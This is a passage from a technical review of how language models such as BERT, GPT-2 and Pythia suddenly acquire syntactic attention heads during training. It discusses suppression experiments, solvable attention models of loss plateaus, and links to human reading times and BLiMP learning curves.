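By step 300,000, the baseline and the briefly suppressed model both have a loss of 1.55 nats, and Chen and colleagues accept that the difference in quality is no longer significant. They describe brief suppression as a way to speed up convergence, which seems right.

The 0.02 nats gained at step 100,000 are equivalent to roughly 18,000 steps of training, and probably fewer. This estimate uses the baseline's average rate of improvement between steps 100,000 and 300,000, when its loss falls by 0.22 nats, or about 0.0011 nats per thousand steps. The loss falls faster near the start of this stretch, so the true head start is probably smaller. Even a permanent lead of 10,000 steps would lower the loss at step 300,000 by no more than about 0.01 nats, which is too little to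 detect with a standard error of 0.01. The equal losses therefore mean that any remaining head start makes little difference, although they don't prove that it has gone.

The two kinds of model may still differ in what they predict. Chen and colleagues compared their outputs by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two models assign to any set of possible answers. If two models agree except that one moves a probability of 0.2 from "nests" to "houses", the distance is 0.2. The average distance between briefly suppressed and baseline models settles above the average distance between baseline models with different seeds. The models' internal vectors, by contrast, drift apart around the two onsets and later become about as similar as those of two baseline runs. Three seeds give only three pairs of baseline models for comparison, so a modest gap in outputs could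 be due to chance.

### Is there a critical learning period?

A critical learning period, a term from biology, is a stretch early in training when a network must learn something or never learn it well. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a related effect in which many techniques for training deep networks bring little or no further benefit after the early epochs (passes through the data). Its method estimates when the benefit ends, so that engineers can drop the technique and save computation. A penalty that helps only during the first 3,000 steps would be an extreme case of this effect.

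Chen and colleagues contradict themselves on whether BERT has a critical learning period for syntactic attention. In the introduction, they suggest that the alternative transition "terminates a critical learning period", because the structure doesn't form if suppression is lifted after that transition. In an appendix on related work, they write that networks learn the suppressed behaviour as soon as they are allowed to, which would mean these phases aren't critical periods. In another appendix, they write that the critical period they observe doesn't persist with longer training.

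These statements concern different experiments. Networks learn syntactic attention promptly after brief suppression, but not after long suppression. The briefly suppressed model's small advantage fades with longer training, but this has little to do with whether the window for learning syntactic attention closes. The introduction's version is the best supported of the three, though the evidence for a block extends only to about step 100,000. The results at step 300,000 don't include any model whose suppression ended after the alternative transition. Such a model might acquire the structure at step 200,000, which would make the effect a long delay rather than a block.

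The effect of timing can be reversed in image classifiers. Chen and colleagues cite a follow-up to the work on neurons that respond to one kind of picture, which found that networks need these neurons only briefly, early in training. Suppressing them would therefore do harm only at the start, whereas suppressing syntactic attention from the start of BERT's training does harm only if it continues for longer.

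Second-language learning offers a broader test of whether early learning prevents later learning. People who start a second language after childhood usually end up less proficient, and one explanation is that learning the first language makes the brain less adaptable. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, looked for this effect in RoBERTa and GPT-2. They trained each model for six passes over 600 million tokens of German or Finnish and six passes over 600 million tokens of English. Some models trained on both languages from the start, and others started English only after finishing German or Finnish.

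The late starters did at least as well in English as the models that had both languages throughout. Extending the training to 48 passes per language didn't produce a critical period either. The models also forgot their first language rapidly once training on it stopped, which adult emigrants generally don't. Constantinescu and colleagues could produce both human patterns only by adding a penalty, after the first language, on changes to the parameters that mattered most for it. They conclude that a critical period is not an inevitable result of statistical learning. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for models trained on recordings of speech to children and tested on telling speech sounds apart.

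These results don't contradict those from blocking syntactic attention in BERT. A network that learns German first can form heads that link verbs to their objects, and those heads may be useful for English, so delaying English doesn't delay learning grammar. The closer human parallel to the block is a deaf child who has no accessible language until late. Constantinescu and colleagues left that case out because it would require training on something other than language.

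They ran one experiment close to this, a smaller comparison with GPT-2 and 100 million tokens per language. One option for the first language was the programming language Java. Starting with Java helped later BLiMP accuracy more than starting with most natural languages did. But Java also has nested structure, and the BLiMP scores varied almost at random from one first language to another.

Constantinescu and colleagues also started a new optimiser when they switched languages, whereas a model in the release experiments has to learn syntactic attention partway through a continuing run. Restarting the optimiser and its warm-up when the penalty ends would show whether the alternative strategy itself prevents syntactic attention from forming, or whether the network just needs larger steps to move away from that strategy.

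## Why do syntactic heads form suddenly?

In an ordinary training run, time and text increase together, so the curves can't show which one delays the syntactic heads. A network may need a minimum amount of text before grammatical patterns stand out from chance regularities. Or it may have seen enough text early on, but the training algorithm takes a long time to find the patterns.

### Varying the amount of text

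In *Attention Head Specialization* (November 2026), Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová trained BERT-Small, which has 4 layers of 8 heads and 512-dimensional vectors, on different amounts of text. Each run used a fixed training set of 1,000 to 60,000 passages of 128 tokens (128,000 to 7.7 million tokens in total), and each larger set contained the smaller ones. They hid the same tokens on every pass through the text, because hiding different ones would have acted like extra data.

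Each run lasted 10,000 steps with 256 passages per step, so the network went through the largest set about 43 times and the smallest 2,560 times. Each network's UAS comes from the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 2,048 other passages (early stopping), to catch the network before it memorised its text. The five seeds at each size changed the starting weights and the order of the passages but not the choice of text.

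As the sets get larger, UAS rises sharply over a limited range of sizes, and the loss curves change abruptly too. Scores for the four most frequent relations rise over the same range. These relations link prepositions, determiners and modifying nouns to the nouns they belong with, and subjects to their verbs. The results also vary more between seeds near the rise. Physicists expect large fluctuations near a phase transition, but seeds would also vary more if each run jumped at a slightly different size for any other reason.

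Early stopping makes the experiment harder to interpret. A network overfits a small set sooner, so its best checkpoint comes earlier, when syntactic heads may not have had time to form. In longer runs of 15,000 steps, UAS still rose abruptly only on the larger sets, which partly addresses this concern. But once a network has memorised its text, hardly any gradient is left to form new heads, so a small set also limits useful training time.

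BERT-Small formed its syntactic heads from at most 7.7 million distinct tokens, the size of the largest set, whereas Chen and colleagues' baseline had processed about 2.6 billion by the structure onset, over 300 times as many. The baseline may need more text than BERT-Small because BERT-Base is a larger network and the two projects define UAS differently, but it's hard to believe that it needs 300 times more. A shortage of text is therefore an unlikely reason for the wait until step 20,000, and slow optimisation is a more likely one.

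### A model with one informative token

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová interpret the rise in UAS using a much simpler attention model that can be solved mathematically, taken from *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026). Each passage in this model consists of $L$ random vectors of length $D$. One of them, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the task is to output that vector. This vector roughly corresponds to the one word in a passage that matters for a prediction, such as the verb when the object is missing.

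The signal is a mixture of a few fixed directions, which the heads have to discover. If $\epsilon$ is the position of the informative token, then

$$X_\ell = \text{noise}_\ell + \delta_{\ell\epsilon}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{f} \theta_f k^*_f$$

where $\delta_{\ell\epsilon}$ is 1 for the informative token and 0 for the others, $k^*_f$ are the hidden directions, and $\theta_f$ sets how strongly each one appears in a particular passage. Each of the $H$ heads has a single learned vector $k_h$. It compares this vector with every token, turns the results into attention weights, and outputs the weighted average. The network's answer is the mean over heads:

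$$f(X) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\sum_{\ell} \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X k_h}{\sqrt{D}}\right)_{\!\ell} X_\ell$$

The alignment $m_{hf} = k_h \cdot k^*_f / D$ measures how far head $h$ has found direction $f$.

One version of the task has two directions. The first always has the same sign, so every head can use it the same way. The second flips sign at random from passage to passage, and a single head can't use both signs. Suppose each passage has ten tokens and no noise, and the second direction raises the informative token's score by 2 in half of the passages and lowers it by 2 in the other half. A head aligned with this direction gives the token a weight of $e^2/(e^2+9)$, or 0.45, in the first half, but only 0.01 in the second. A head that points the opposite way has the reverse pattern. The token's average weight over the two heads is therefore 0.23 in every passage, compared with 0.10 under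 uniform attention.

Whether the heads split in this way depends on the ratio of training passages to dimensions, $\alpha = N/D$. As $N$ and $D$ go to infinity with $\alpha$ fixed, the best solution changes at a critical value of $\alpha$. Below it, both heads align equally with the constant direction and not at all with the flipping one. Above it, they split and the error falls faster. The error curve has a kink at the critical value, so the change is a phase transition in the strict sense.

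Even here, however, the alignment doesn't jump. It starts from zero at the critical ratio and grows continuously, which physicists call a second-order transition.

### Stronger features first

In another version of the task, each direction has a different average strength, $\nu_f$, which is the variance of $\theta_f$. The heads then find the directions one after another as the data increase, from strongest to weakest. *Attention Head Specialization* also includes a calculation of the least data from which any method could recover a direction:

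$$\frac{N}{D} > \frac{1}{\nu_f^2}$$

With 4,000 dimensions and strengths of 5 and 4, finding the stronger direction takes more than 160 passages, and finding the weaker one takes more than 250. A direction half as strong requires four times as much data. The attention heads need more data than this minimum, but they learn the directions in the same order.

This is a form of simplicity bias that doesn't depend on how training proceeds. With little data, the solution that minimises the regularised training loss contains only the strong directions.

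BERT-Small's results fit this cascade less well. In the solvable model, two directions appear together only if they are equally strong. The four common relations appear over the same range of dataset sizes, although they are almost certainly not equally frequent or equally useful for prediction. This may be because, in English, the parent in all four usually comes shortly after the dependent. A head that learned to attend one or two words to the right would raise all four scores at once. Comparing each score with that of a fixed-offset rule at every dataset size would test this.

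The roles of the heads also differ. Clark and colleagues found BERT heads that each track a particular relation, but Sagitova and colleagues found that ordinary softmax heads in their model learn mixtures of directions. With two directions, for example, different heads learn different sums and differences of the two. The model can explain why heads come to differ, but it doesn't reproduce the specialization that Clark and colleagues observed.

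Heads can also differ without having learned anything useful. If the penalty on large weights is weak, then over an intermediate range of $\alpha$ the two heads differ only in directions unrelated to the signal, because they have fitted noise in the training sample. When this becomes the best solution, the heads need more data to specialise usefully. Varied attention patterns therefore don't by themselves show useful specialisation. UAS is a safer measure because it compares attention with annotated parses of other text.

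### From dataset size to training time

To connect the amount of data to the timing of a jump, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová consider the same network when it gets new passages at every step. At the start, the heads' vectors are random and almost unaligned with the signal. At exactly zero alignment the loss has no slope, so nothing would push the heads in any direction. With a slight alignment there is a slight push, and the push grows in proportion to the alignment:

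$$\frac{dm}{dt} = C\,m, \qquad m(t) = m(0)\,e^{Ct}$$

The constant $C$ measures how sharply the loss curves downwards along the strongest direction. Take $C = 1$ and an initial alignment of 0.001. Growing to 0.1 takes $\ln 100$, or 4.6 units of time. The fall in loss is proportional to the square of the alignment, at least while the alignment is small. If both rules held all the way to an alignment of 1, the figures would be these:

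| Time | Alignment | Share of the total fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0001% |
| 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 4.6 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 6.9 | 1 | 100% |

The alignment grows tenfold in every interval, so nothing special happens at time 4.6. But on an ordinary graph, the loss looks flat for two-thirds of the time and then drops sharply. In reality, growth slows near the end, so the drop levels off gradually, but the long flat stretch remains.

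The same constant determines how much data the heads need. With a fixed dataset and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, the training objective near zero alignment is approximately

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}}{D} \approx \text{constant} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\lambda - \alpha C\right)m^2$$

While $\alpha C$ is smaller than $\lambda$, zero alignment is stable and the heads stay there. Once $\alpha$ exceeds $\lambda/C$, zero alignment becomes unstable, so any small deviation grows and the heads specialise.

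The time needed for specialisation also depends on the starting point. With random initial weights of scale $\eta$, the first alignment is about $\eta/\sqrt{D}$. Growing from there to a fixed level takes about $\ln(\sqrt{D}/\eta)/C$. After dividing each threshold by its natural scale, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová get the same limit for both:

$$\frac{\alpha_c}{\lambda} \to \frac{1}{C}, \qquad \frac{t_c}{\ln(\sqrt{D}/\eta)} \to \frac{1}{C}$$

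So if one direction has half the curvature of another, learning it first would take twice as much data and time. This precisely links a transition in the amount of data to a sudden drop during training.

Training in this model starts with a faster phase if the signal has a constant part. In a simulation by Sagitova and colleagues with 10,000 dimensions, both heads started to align with the constant direction by about time 1 but split over the flipping direction only at about time 10. They conjecture that as $D$ grows, the split time divided by the logarithm above becomes the same in every run, and the transition around the split becomes sharp.

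Because of the logarithm, the curve sharpens very slowly as $D$ grows. For BERT-Base's 768 dimensions, $\sqrt{D}$ is about 28. With $\eta = 1$ and $C = 1$, growing from 1/28 to 1 takes 3.3 units of time, and the last tenfold increase takes 2.3 of them. At that width, exponential growth would produce a fairly gentle curve unless the initial weights were very small. If BERT's heads followed this model, something else would have to make the jump so steep.

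### How much the theory establishes

The critical ratios come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that averages over random datasets by considering several copies of the trained network at once. The calculation assumes replica symmetry, meaning that every pair of copies is equally similar. Nobody has proved this for this model, whose loss can have several separate minima. The assumption is reasonable in the cases studied, since simulations with 2,000 to 6,000 dimensions agree with the predictions.

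The equality of the two rescaled thresholds requires narrower conditions. It applies only to the first direction that the heads learn, and it requires taking the number of dimensions to infinity and then the initial weights to zero. For the fixed dataset, it also requires an extremely strong penalty and a correspondingly large amount of data. *Attention Head Specialization* reports a simulation with 5,000 dimensions and a moderate penalty in which both transitions came close to $1/C$, so the equality seems to hold approximately outside these limits.

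Applying the theory to BERT is a much larger step, because the solvable network has a single layer and learns only where to attend. *Attention Head Specialization* concludes that the BERT-Small results "strongly suggest" a statistical phase transition, but acknowledges that finite experiments can't establish a singularity. Even "strongly suggest" overstates the evidence, since nobody has checked whether the rise gets steeper and settles at a predictable dataset size as the network gets wider.

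### Attention and weights that depend on each other

A second solvable model, from *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025), includes what the network does with a token after attending to it, which the first model leaves out. The target depends only on the last of $T$ random tokens, each with $d$ dimensions. The network has to learn to attend to that token and to learn a matrix $W$ that transforms it into the right answer.

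Each task is hard to learn without the other. Attention starts out uniform, so the last token has a weight of only $1/T$, and the training signal for $W$ is faint. And as long as $W$ is zero, extra attention to the last token doesn't improve the answer, so attention has no training signal at all. $W$ therefore has to improve a little first. After that, better attention strengthens the signal for $W$, and a better $W$ strengthens the signal for attention. Zucchet and colleagues derive the time needed to leave the plateau:

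$$t \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets how large a fall in loss counts as leaving it. With $d = 64$, $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and 512 tokens, this comes to about 16,600 units of time. With 128 tokens it is about 3,400.

Their equations also allow faster-than-exponential growth. Once $W$ is correct, the last token's attention weight grows at a rate roughly proportional to its own square, as long as the weight is small. Starting from 1/512, it takes about 510 units of time to reach 0.1 and fewer than 20 more to reach 0.5, which looks far more like a jump than the exponential curve does. The softmax produces the square because a small weight reduces both the signal that reaches the head and how much the weight changes when the score changes.

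Zucchet and colleagues found similar plateaus in a standard transformer with two layers of four heads, trained with Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives. The plateau's length grew as the number of tokens to the power 0.8, whereas the equations predict slightly faster than proportional growth. Training with plain gradient descent made the plateau much longer. The equations are therefore a good guide to which factors matter, but they can't predict how many steps a real network will need.

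Repetition shortens the plateau. If the relevant token occurs $B$ times in a passage, the plateau is about $B$ times shorter, because attention only has to find one of the $B$ places. Showing one token more often across the dataset also helps, because the network learns to handle that token first, and the improved attention then helps it learn the others. Too much of this kind of repetition slows later learning and, in realistic networks, also causes overfitting. BERT-Small went through its largest training set 43 times, so repetition may have helped its heads form from relatively little text.

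### What changes during a plateau

In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024), Gopalani, Lubana and Hu looked for the cause of such a drop in a BERT trained on numbers. The network had 4 layers of 8 heads, the same layout as BERT-Small. It had to fill in missing entries in 7 × 7 matrices of rank two, in which every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows. About 30% of the entries were missing, and the visible ones were usually enough to work out the rest.

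The loss plateaued until about step 15,000 and then dropped suddenly. The learning rate was constant and every step used new matrices, so neither the schedule nor memorised examples can explain the drop. During the plateau, the network copied the visible numbers and put zero in the gaps. Its squared error on the gaps was 0.2236, almost exactly the error from always answering zero, which equals the variance of the entries (2/9, or 0.2222).

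To see what attention contributed, Gopalani and colleagues replaced every head's attention weights with uniform ones. This made no difference during the plateau, but in the finished network it raised the error on the gaps from 0.0128 to 0.2183, close to the plateau level. By then, some heads attended to entries in the same row as the gap and others to entries in the same column. The sudden drop therefore coincided with the network's switch to a method that depended on attention.

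They also retrained one type of component at a time from random weights, keeping the others fixed at their final values. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, learned without a plateau, and so did the vectors for the numbers. The attention layers had a plateau, and the vectors that encode position had the longest, lasting almost until step 40,000. This suggests that the parts of the network that combine information from different positions are slow to learn even when the rest of the network is already trained.

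But good attention alone is not enough. When Gopalani and colleagues transplanted the finished network's attention weights into the network from step 4,000, the error on the gaps was still 0.2246. The other components couldn't yet use the heads' output, just as attention is useless in Zucchet and colleagues' model until $W$ begins to improve.

Two of the same researchers, Gopalani and Hu (2025), tracked attention during the plateau in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* They trained a transformer with one layer and one head to take 16 numbers and output the first one, followed by the sum of each adjacent pair, modulo 17. For an input that begins 3, 5, 16, the output begins 3, 8, 4. Each output depends on one or two particular inputs, so the ideal attention pattern is obvious.

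The share of attention on the right positions rises gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, with much of the rise coming before the loss drops. Between steps 50 and 150, attention improves steadily while the loss hardly changes. The network gets the first output right early because that only requires copying. For the other outputs, it tends to repeat a single number, and its internal vectors at different output positions become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95.

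In this experiment, Gopalani and Hu used linear attention, which has no exponentials, so the softmax isn't necessary for a plateau followed by a sudden drop. It can make a jump steeper, as the calculation above shows.

### Supplying the right attention pattern

If slow learning of attention causes the plateau, helping attention should shorten it. Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention scores at the right positions by a constant throughout training. With a factor of 10, the model learned much faster, and its internal vectors became parallel only briefly and to a lesser degree. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 prolonged the plateau. The plateau disappeared when they fixed the query and key weights, and the token vectors these act on, at their final values and trained the later components from scratch. Fixing only the feed-forward layer or only the token vectors didn't remove it.

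This is stronger evidence than the timing alone, because the researchers changed attention and the plateau changed with it, in both directions. But it doesn't explain why attention itself is slow to learn, which Gopalani and Hu leave open.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and three co-authors tested what makes an attention pattern hard to find. In one task, the input is a string of bits, and each output bit depends on whether a certain subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The subsets stay the same throughout training, so the network has to discover which positions matter for each output.

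With 16 input bits and subsets of three, a one-layer transformer learned the outputs one after another, each in a sudden drop in loss. The order and timing differed between seeds. In one drop examined closely, two heads shifted together from attending almost uniformly to attending to the right positions. With subsets of eight, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but adding a bonus to the right positions' attention scores in every head let it learn the task in under 1,000.

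Subsets of about half the bits are the hardest, and very small or very large ones are the easiest, perhaps because there are more ways to choose about half the bits. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8, and only one way to choose all 16. With 32 bits, there are about 600 million ways to choose half, and the network failed at nearly everything except the simplest patterns.

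Their other task is a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on itself and its two neighbours. The attention pattern is always this window of three cells, but the plateau was longer for longer rows. With 512 cells, a four-layer network made no progress in 10,000 steps. With a bonus on the right window, the plateau lasted about 100 steps for any row length. Changing the number of colours or rules mostly did not affect the plateau's length, which suggests that the delay came from finding the right cells rather than from learning what to calculate from them.

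More heads helped in both tasks. In the task with bits, even a model with 128 one-dimensional heads learned quickly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* proposes that this is because each head is a separate attempt at finding the right pattern. This would also help explain why the timing differs between seeds, since the random starting weights determine how near the closest head is to a useful pattern.

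### What carries over to natural language

Odd-or-even tasks are unusually hard to search because finding two of three relevant bits gives no information about the answer. In grammar, by contrast, a head that puts slightly more weight on verbs than on other words already helps a little in predicting the verbs' objects. BERT should therefore get some training signal well before a head finds the right pattern, so we have less reason to expect a completely flat plateau. In Chen and colleagues' baseline, the loss did keep falling slowly before the structure onset.

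A language model also has other ways to lower its loss. In the synthetic tasks, weakening the right attention pattern only prolonged the plateau, since nothing else solves the task, whereas suppressing syntactic attention in BERT let another strategy develop sooner. Rewarding syntactic attention made the jump in UAS happen earlier, as expected from the synthetic experiments, but led to a higher loss later on. The bonus in a synthetic task encourages the complete solution, but a parse captures only some of what a network needs to predict words.

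The near-parallel vectors do occur in language models, but perhaps too early to explain BERT's structure onset. Gopalani and Hu found average similarities above 0.9 soon after the start of training in Pythia, a family of left-to-right models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, another such model, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 by step 600. BERT's onset comes thousands of steps later. The dip in the baseline's intrinsic dimension just before the onset might be a related effect, but that measure compares different passages, whereas Gopalani and Hu compared positions within one output.

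The best-supported idea to carry over is that attention learns slowly because only one of many words is useful. If so, attention should learn more slowly on longer passages. This could help explain why Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' networks, trained on short sentence pairs, learned grammatical relations earlier than Chen and colleagues' networks, trained on 512-token passages. BERT-Small, trained on 128-token passages, also formed its syntactic heads early, within 10,000 steps.

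According to Zucchet and colleagues' formula, going from 512 tokens to 128 shortens the plateau by a factor of nearly five, and their measurements on a standard transformer imply a factor of about three. The three BERT set-ups match the predicted direction, but they differ in many ways besides length. The prediction is also harder to apply to real text, where a word's parent is usually close by, so a network that has learned to favour nearby positions has far fewer than 512 candidates to search. Retraining BERT-Base on 128-token passages, with the number of tokens per step and everything else unchanged, would show how much of the delay until step 20,000 is due to passage length.

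## Do left-to-right language models acquire syntax in the same way?

Most current language models, including those behind chatbots, are left-to-right models. Unlike BERT, they predict each token from the earlier tokens only. Chang and Bergen describe how research on model behaviour concentrated on BERT at first and moved to left-to-right models after the rise of GPT-3. If syntactic heads formed suddenly only in masked models, the finding would have little bearing on the models most people now use.

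Left-to-right models may acquire syntax differently. When BERT fills the gap in "My bird builds ugly ___", the blank marker has its own query, so an attention head can link the gap directly to its parent, "builds". A left-to-right model predicts "nests" at the position of "ugly", the last word in its input. Its heads can link "nests" to "builds" only once "nests" is part of the input, which is too late to help predict it. The link can still help predict later words, but this benefit is less direct than in BERT.

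### UAS and BLiMP accuracy in Pythia and GPT-2

Aoyama and Wilcox looked for the jump in three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and in very small GPT-2 models with at most two layers. They trained the GPT-2 models themselves, for about ten passes over a billion tokens of web text.

In Pythia, UAS jumps at about 512 million tokens and BLiMP accuracy rises sharply straight afterwards, much as in BERT. In GPT-2, however, BLiMP accuracy starts climbing steeply at 4 million tokens, pauses at around 32 to 64 million tokens while UAS jumps, and then climbs again. Only the second climb comes after the UAS jump, as the rise in BERT does. The first may come from learning common word sequences, which is enough for an accuracy of about 60%. The early checkpoints are spaced at doubling intervals, so each of these token counts could be off by a factor of two.

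The timing differs a great deal between models. The step counts for GPT-2 below assume batches of four full passages of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Tokens per step | Tokens at the UAS jump | Steps at the UAS jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer GPT-2 | about 4,100 | 16–64 million | 4,000–16,000 |
| Pythia | about 2.1 million | about 512 million | about 250 |
| Chen and colleagues' BERT | 131,000 | 2.6 billion | 20,000 |

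The jump in syntactic ability doesn't occur at the same number of tokens or steps in every training run. Aoyama and Wilcox found that changing GPT-2's batch size moved the jump, so its timing seems to depend on both the amount of text and the number of updates. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the timing of induction heads, another kind of specialised attention head, doesn't depend on model size, but leaves open whether this holds for syntactic attention.

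BERT is the slowest of the three on both counts. This may be partly because it makes predictions for only 15% of its tokens. By its structure onset it had made about 390 million predictions, not far from Pythia's 512 million. But GPT-2 needed far fewer, so the number of predictions can't be the only factor.

### Suppressing syntactic attention in GPT-2

Aoyama and Wilcox also trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a version of the syntactic regularizer, setting $\lambda$ to either 0.001, as in the BERT experiment, or 0.01. UAS rises briefly under the weaker penalty, then falls to almost zero by the end of training. It hardly rises under the stronger one.

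After the point where the jump would normally happen, the ordinary model has the highest BLiMP accuracy, followed by the weakly penalised model and then the strongly penalised one. Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure in BERT at only one strength, so this gradation is new evidence that grammatical ability depends on the structure. This evidence isn't decisive, because three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. A stronger penalty also interferes more with whatever else the heads do, and the GPT-2 experiment lacked the rewarded model that served as a partial control for BERT.

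How the penalty harms the model is also less clear than in BERT. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the model has to predict "are" at the position of "cabinet", so some head must carry information there from "keys". In a spaCy-style parse, "cabinet" is linked to "to", which is linked to "keys", so the penalty doesn't cover attention directly from "cabinet" to "keys". It does cover attention from "are" back to "keys", but by then the model has already predicted the verb. The model may need the penalised links to build representations that it uses later in the sentence, or the penalty may harm the network more generally.

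### Syntactic heads and human reading times

Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in human readers. People spend longer on less predictable words, and a language model provides a measure of predictability called surprisal, the negative log-probability of a word given the words before it. To see how well a model's surprisals match human reading, they fitted two regressions to recorded reading times. One used the length and frequency of the current and preceding words, and the other added their surprisals. The improvement in log-likelihood measures the model's fit to readers:

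$$\Delta LL = LL_{\text{base + surprisal}} - LL_{\text{base}}$$

During training, this fit improves at first and then usually gets worse, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text. In 2023, Oh and Schuler placed the peak at about two billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that the formation of specialised heads mattered more than the number of tokens. Besides syntactic heads, they tracked induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is "A", an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and makes another "B" more likely.

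In three of the four collections of reading times, models whose induction heads form early also reach their best fit early, across three orders of magnitude in the amount of training text. The relationship fails in the fourth, MECO, which has some known errors. The fit of a GPT-2 with no attention layers never declines, which also suggests that attention plays a role in the decline. Induction heads require heads in two layers to work together, so a one-layer GPT-2 can't form them. Its fit still declines, so induction heads can't explain the whole effect.

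However, the timing matches only loosely. Pythia's UAS jumps at about 512 million tokens, but its fit to readers peaks at about two billion. Its induction heads emerge closer to that peak, between one and two billion tokens.

To test whether particular heads worsen the fit, Aoyama and Wilcox switched off one head at a time and correlated the change in fit with how syntactic, or how induction-like, each head was. This gave 200 correlations across five models, five checkpoints, four collections of reading times and two head scores. One correlation, for the 70-million-parameter Pythia at two billion tokens, was 0.7. The more induction-like a head was, the more the fit improved when they switched it off. But the correlations generally had opposite signs in GPT-2 and Pythia.

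They report that none of the correlations remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 200 tests, the threshold would be 0.00025. This is hard to reconcile with their own example, a correlation of 0.7 across 48 heads, which has a p-value well below one in a million under the standard test. A few extreme heads might make that test unreliable. The better argument against blaming particular heads is that the same Pythia model's correlation stays below 0.2 at every checkpoint on Provo, another of the four collections.

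Suppressing the structure during training had a clearer effect. By the end of training, GPT-2 models trained with the syntactic penalty tended to fit reading times better than the ordinary model. The details varied:

- On the Natural Stories collection, the fit levelled off under the weaker penalty and kept improving under the stronger one.
- On the Dundee collection, the penalised models fitted worse around the time of the usual jump, but then declined less and ended up ahead.
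- In many other cases the decline became smaller without disappearing.

A similar penalty against induction heads gave mixed results, and on MECO it made the fit worse at both strengths.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose a different explanation for the peak. A reader's eyes often move on before the brain has fully processed the preceding words, so reading times may mostly reflect short word sequences. They found that Pythia's surprisals match reading times best when they most resemble the statistics of two- and three-word sequences, at around step 1,000. Specialised heads could still play a role, since heads that draw on wider context would pull predictions away from those statistics. Comparing the suppressed models' predictions with word-sequence counts would help determine whether the penalty improves the fit by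 keeping predictions closer to those statistics.

Suppression improved GPT-2's fit to readers but harmed its grammar, so a better fit does not imply better grammar. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, also found that the two can diverge when a model's memory limits change during training.

### Different rules have different learning curves

The BLiMP curves for Pythia and GPT-2 are averages over 67 sets of sentence pairs, and the models don't improve on all the sets together. *Fifty shapes of BLiMP* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2024) plots each set separately for six Pythia models and four small models based on the Llama architecture. In Pythia, 46% of the curves rose quickly and then levelled off. Another 13% were S-shaped, with a sudden rise after a slow start, 15% were flat, and 4% dipped before recovering. The remaining 22% ended lower than they had been earlier or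 never settled.

Some curves from the same area of grammar were near mirror images, especially in the smaller models, so they cancelled out in the average. A model that always prefers singular verbs would produce this pattern, because it would get every pair with a singular subject right and every pair with a plural subject wrong.

A flat curve can also be misleading. One set contrasts "her" with "herself", and nearly all the models score almost perfectly on it from the start. Bunzeck and Zarrieß point out that "her" is about 27 times as common as "herself" in a large web corpus, so a model can succeed by preferring the more frequent word.

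The lack of S-shaped curves in the larger Pythia models is weak evidence that they learn gradually. Ten checkpoints covered the first 10% of training (about 30 billion tokens), so a jump at 512 million tokens could easily fall before or between them.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked in ordinary pretraining for something similar to grokking, in which a network does well on its training examples long before it does well on new ones. They saved checkpoints every 100 steps for the first 2,000 steps. From each BLiMP pair, they took the shortest phrases that contained the grammatical contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They counted the pair as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

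They trained a left-to-right model with 60 million parameters from three seeds. In the table, the delay is the number of steps between reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching 80% on unexposed pairs. The last column shows the increase in attention from the tested word to the word that determines its form, in the head where that increase was largest.

| Contrast | Delay in each seed | Median step at which unexposed pairs reach 80% | Largest gain in attention weight |
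|---|---|---|---|
| this sketch / this sketches | 500, 200, 100 | 700 | 0.81 |
| Paula references / Paula reference | 500, 300, 400 | 600 | 0.35 |
| The students perform / The student perform | 300, 900, not reached | 800 | 0.63 |
| The mushroom went bad / The mushroom gone bad | 500, 600, 500 | 1,000 | 0.35 |
| There is soon to be / There is willing to be | 500, 400, 400 | 1,100 | 0.61 |

Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such long delays. But they don't control for word frequency, and exposed phrases probably contain more common words. The model may learn the grammar of common nouns and verbs first, whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. Splits matched for word frequency would distinguish these explanations.

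The choice of contrasts also favours finding a delay. Muckatira and colleagues first excluded sets that the model learned too early, never learned well, or that didn't suit the method. They then dropped one of the remaining six because it had no delay in any seed, so it is fairer to say that five of the six eligible sets had a delay.

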